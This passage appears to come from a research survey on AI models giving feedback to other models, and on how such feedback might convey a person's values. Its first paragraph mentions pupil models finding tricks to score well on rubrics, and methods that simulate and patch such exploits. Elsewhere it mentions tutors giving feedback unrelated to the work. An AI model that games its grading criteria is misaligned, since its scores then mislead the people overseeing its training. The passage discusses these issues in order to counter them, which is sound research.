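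Other systems adapt to the pupil's faults. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the pupil's errors to revise its criteria during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) also changes its rubrics during training and, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), adds rules against tricks the pupil has found for scoring well. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a pupil might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins, which requires a prediction about the pupil, but only about how it might cheat.

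A tutor can see a pupil's answers and still give feedback that doesn't fit them. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), language models comment on one another's work, and a tutor asked only for constructive feedback could write comments unrelated to the pupil's reasoning. To prevent this, the tutor had to name a concept from the question before writing its criticism.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI feedback provider models how its pupil will update and uses that model to choose feedback that conveys a person's values. Relevant work may exist under another name, since research on distillation, rubrics and tutoring uses different terms. A suitable experiment would have the same provider give the same number of ratings with and without a model of the pupil, then ask the person whose values were being taught to judge the pupil's behaviour in new situations.

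The results on skills may not carry over to values. Liu and Wu could discard every lesson based on a false profile because a program could check whether the pupil had finished a task, but no program can check in the same way whether a pupil has understood what someone values. The teacher may also have learned those values imperfectly, in which case a good learner model would help it pass on its own mistakes faster. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, but that some human judgements may still be needed to align models with people's actual values, or at least to test whether they are aligned.
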